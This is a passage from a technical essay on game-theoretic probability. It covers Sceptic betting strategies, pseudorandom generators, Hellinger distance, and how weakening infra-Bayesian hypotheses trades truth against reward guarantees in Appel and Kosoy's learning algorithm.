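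If the sum is finite, every event of probability zero under the fair coin also has probability zero under the real distribution, including the event that Sceptic's capital tends to infinity. *How powerful are integer-valued martingales?* (2010) gives a two-way version, in which the two distributions have the same events of probability zero. *A Goldbach-Type Problem for Random Multiplicative Functions* (2026) notes that the two-way version can fail if the outcomes of some tosses are certain, but that the direction needed here still holds.

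These results concern endless games, but Vovk's *Logic of subjective probability* gives a bound for finite records. If Sceptic has turned 1 unit into *K* by betting against the fair coin, a second bettor who bets against the real chances can guarantee having at least √(*K*/4.26). The number 4.26 is the product of 1 + 4/(*n* + 2)² over all tosses. The second bettor puts half the stake on a copy of Sceptic's bets, adjusted for the different odds, and the other half on a bet that pays when the adjustment makes the copy lose value.

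If Sceptic reached 10,000, the second bettor would have at least 48. Because the second bettor is betting against the truth, Ville's inequality limits the probability of reaching 48 to at most 1/48. So Sceptic reaches 10,000 with probability at most about 2%, and a million with probability at most about 0.2%. At level 100 the bound is 21%, so "never refuted" describes the endless game better than it describes a test with a low threshold.

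The chances in this example don't depend on earlier outcomes. Vovk's *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) covers forecasts that do. It compares a reliable forecaster with another who never rules out anything the reliable one considers possible. If the bettors set aside a little capital for strategies that Vovk constructs, their capital against the other forecaster stays bounded exactly when the squared Hellinger distances between the two sets of forecasts have a finite sum. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) restates Vovk's earlier version, in which a sequence that is random for one computable distribution is also random for another exactly when this sum is finite.

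A partial hypothesis can be false in this way if just one of its members is close enough to the real distribution. For example, if the real chance of a 1 on round *n* is 0.4 + 1/(*n* + 2), A is false on every round. But every bet against A must be acceptable under the member with a constant chance of 0.4, and the squared differences between the real chances and 0.4 have a finite sum, so no Sceptic has a positive probability of becoming infinitely rich against A.

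### A deterministic world

Suppose a program computes all the bits from a secret 256-bit seed. The program and the seed together allow only one sequence, so that sequence has probability one. The fair-coin distribution gives it a lower probability, so "fair coin" fails the truth condition. A is also false if the source ever produces a 1, because the chance of that 1 was 1, not 0.4 or less. B is true if every pair matches, since B restricts only which outcomes are possible.

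A Sceptic who knows the seed can double the capital on every bit. A Sceptic who knows only the program can divide the initial unit among all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and bet each part on the sequence that its seed would produce. The part on the right seed is worth 2ⁿ⁻²⁵⁶ after *n* bits, which exceeds a million by the 276th bit. But this Sceptic would have to run the program about 10⁷⁷ times to work out the bets.

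Cryptographers call a generator secure if no feasible program can distinguish its output from fair tosses noticeably better than by guessing. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. If this one is secure and its seed was chosen at random, a Sceptic with feasible computing power reaches a capital of *c* with a probability hardly greater than 1/*c*. Otherwise, one could distinguish the bits from fair tosses by watching that Sceptic's capital.

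The limit on computing time is essential because one of the computable bettors in the definition of randomness has the seed written into its program and becomes infinitely rich. *Resource Bounded Measure* (2011) therefore defines probability measures relative to a limit on computing resources.

A deterministic source can also defeat a particular Sceptic without any secret. Against a fair coin, the payoffs on 0 and 1 must average 1, so at least one of them is at most 1. If Reality always picks such an outcome, Sceptic's capital never grows. *Derandomization in Game-theoretic Probability* (2014) constructs strategies for Reality that also make the sequence obey a chosen law of probability. Reality combines Sceptic's strategy with one whose capital becomes infinite if the law fails, and keeps the combined capital from growing.

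### Is the true distribution a fact?

At least three distributions describe the same generator. Given the seed, each bit has probability 0 or 1. If the seed is unknown and every seed is equally likely, the first bits are close to fair, but the later ones are determined once the earlier ones are enough to identify the seed. For someone who cannot compute the seed from the earlier bits, the fair coin is the best practical description. "Fair coin" is true only under the third description, so whether it meets the truth condition depends on which description we choose.

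This supports the view that the true distribution is a modelling choice. The coin with deviations of 1/(*n* + 2) also supports it, because even an infinite record could not show for certain whether that coin or a fair one produced it. Vovk's betting game does not require a true distribution, and he assumes one only to connect the game with standard probability theory. Huttegger and colleagues suggest that agreement between people is arguably our best proxy for objectivity. Two people whose distributions agree on which events have probability zero will eventually make nearly the same predictions, and it may not matter which of them was right at the start.

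The opposing case rests on mechanisms. Suppose an engineer built a device that tosses a 1 with chance 0.5 + 1/(*n* + 2) on toss *n*. One long run might never reveal the difference from a fair coin, but restarting the device would. The first toss after each restart has a 0.833 chance of being a 1, so a Sceptic who bets only on first tosses typically reaches a capital of 100 after 19 restarts. The deviation is therefore a fact about the device. Infra-Bayesian theory also requires a real distribution to state its guarantees, because it defines regret using the expected reward in the real environment.

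The argument from restarts seems convincing for devices, but it requires a decision about what counts as a restart. If we restart the pseudorandom generator with the same seed, it produces the same bits each time, whereas with a new random seed the bits look fair. We choose the procedure, but once we have specified a repeatable one, its chances are plausibly a matter of fact. The case for a true distribution is much weaker for a single history that nobody can restart, such as that of the whole world.

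### False yet harmless

In the earlier model, a button pays 1 unit with a chance between 0.3 and 0.9. If the real chance is 0.95, the model is false, and a Sceptic who bets on 0.95 typically refutes it at level 100 after about 276 presses. But an agent who presses the button because the model guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.3 still gets more than that.

If the real chance were 0.2, the model would again be false, and a Sceptic who bet on 0.2 would typically need about 179 presses to refute it. This time the agent would receive 0.1 units per press less than the model guarantees. Sceptic's capital measures how badly the observations fit the model, and it can grow about as fast when the misfit is harmless as when it is harmful.

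A learner that discards refuted models can lose a useful one over a harmless error. With 100 models and δ = 0.01, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm would remove the model after about 2,100 presses if its forecasts settled at 0.95. Their regret bound would then no longer guarantee the model's value. The learner could avoid this by dropping the upper limit and keeping only "the chance is at least 0.3", which is true and has the same value. Appel and Kosoy's surrogate models likewise each keep only a lower limit on reward.

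Another approach in learning theory adds a term to the regret bound that grows with the distance between the real environment and the learner's models. Appel and Kosoy object that this approach usually requires the models to be approximately right everywhere, while realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions.

Errors too small ever to lead to refutation tend to cause little loss. Suppose an agent trusts the claim that a coin is fair, always guesses 0, and earns 1 unit for each correct guess. If the real chance of a 1 is above 0.5 on each toss, the agent's total expected shortfall from 0.5 per toss is the sum of the deviations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(*ST*) over *T* tosses, where *S* is the sum of the squared deviations. If *S* is finite, the shortfall grows no faster than √*T*, a rate at which regret can grow even with good learning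 algorithms. For the deviations of 1/(*n* + 2), the expected shortfall is only about 13 units in a million tosses.

### What weakening a hypothesis costs

Weakening a false hypothesis can make it true, and it leaves Sceptic fewer bets. The cost is usually a lower guarantee.

Suppose a safe action always earns 0.5 units, while a risky action earns 1 unit with a true chance of 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The model gives only a minimum for that chance. The table shows the effect of lowering the minimum. Its third column gives the most that Sceptic can collect, per unit staked, when the risky action earns nothing.

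| Minimum chance in the model | Worst-case value of the best action | Sceptic's largest payoff | Typical tries needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 204 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | Model is true |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Model is true |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Model is true |

The best model in the table has a minimum of 0.6, because it is the strongest true one. Lowering the minimum to 0.5 reduces the guaranteed reward by 0.1 per round, and the only benefit is protection against bad luck. Lowering it to 0 doesn't reduce the guaranteed reward any further, because the safe action already guarantees 0.5, but it leaves Sceptic no useful bet. Nothing could then refute the model, and it would no longer give the agent a reason to try the risky action.

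The trade-off depends on which distributions we add. Dropping the upper limit in the button example removed Sceptic's bets on too many payments but left the worst-case value at 0.3. The upper limit would matter if the agent's goal were instead to predict when the button would not pay.

Appel and Kosoy enlarge a model to include every distribution within Hellinger distance ε of it, which lowers its worst-case value by at most √2 × ε. With ε = 0.01, a minimum chance of 0.7 falls to about 0.687. Over T rounds, the enlargement also raises the limit on the total squared distance between the forecasts and a true model by 8 × T × ε². For 10,000 rounds, this increase is 8 at ε = 0.01 and 800 at ε = 0.1. A smaller ε reduces the increase but requires more models to cover the same list.

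### Truth as survival

One could avoid the question of the true distribution by defining truth through betting. Given a class of bettors and a level *c*, a hypothesis is true of a record if no bettor in the class reaches *c* against it. On this definition, "fair coin" can be true of pseudorandom bits for bettors with limited computing power and false for someone who holds the seed. Definitions of randomness are already relative in this way. *The Smallest Probability Interval a Sequence Is Random for* (2021) compares six types of randomness, and those based on betting differ in the strategies they allow Sceptic.

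This definition keeps more of the infra-Bayesian guarantees than one might expect. Appel and Kosoy's proof of their regret bound assumes that a model is true, but it uses this assumption only to limit the probability that the algorithm wrongly removes the model or that the forecasts overstate the rewards by more than the bound allows. On any history where neither happens, the rest of the proof also works for a false model.

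To rule out wrongful removal, the class needs only one bettor for each model, the Sceptic described earlier, who bets against that model using the market's forecasts.

The cap on the pessimistic bettor's wealth holds whatever happens, so the forecasts can overstate the actual rewards by at most about 2√(*T* ln 2), or 167 units over 10,000 rounds. This limit doesn't depend on the model. The learner's random choice of actions still adds some luck, but the environment doesn't need to have a distribution. A learner using a model that survives therefore earns about the same reward as one using a true model.

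But a hypothesis can survive without being true. Claims about actions the agent never takes always survive, so the reward guarantee depends on a learner that explores, as Appel and Kosoy's does. Defensive forecasts can also survive, so the definition makes sense only for hypotheses fixed beforehand.

Under this definition, two models can also survive even though their intersection fails, which cannot happen with two true models. After the record 11, no Sceptic has more than 1 unit against B or more than 2.5² = 6.25 units against A, so both models survive at level 100. But the only distribution in both sets always produces 0s, so the record contradicts it.

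The most serious loss is the guarantee in advance. If a model is true, it will survive the algorithm's test with probability at least 1 − δ, and the designer can calculate this before the first round. Survival so far implies nothing about the next round. A button can give rewards at the promised rate for 1,000 presses and then stop forever, and the model would count as true until its losses refuted it. A designer who assumes that a model is true might be wrong, but the assumption covers future rounds, whereas a record of survival covers them only if we also assume that the environment will keep behaving as it has.
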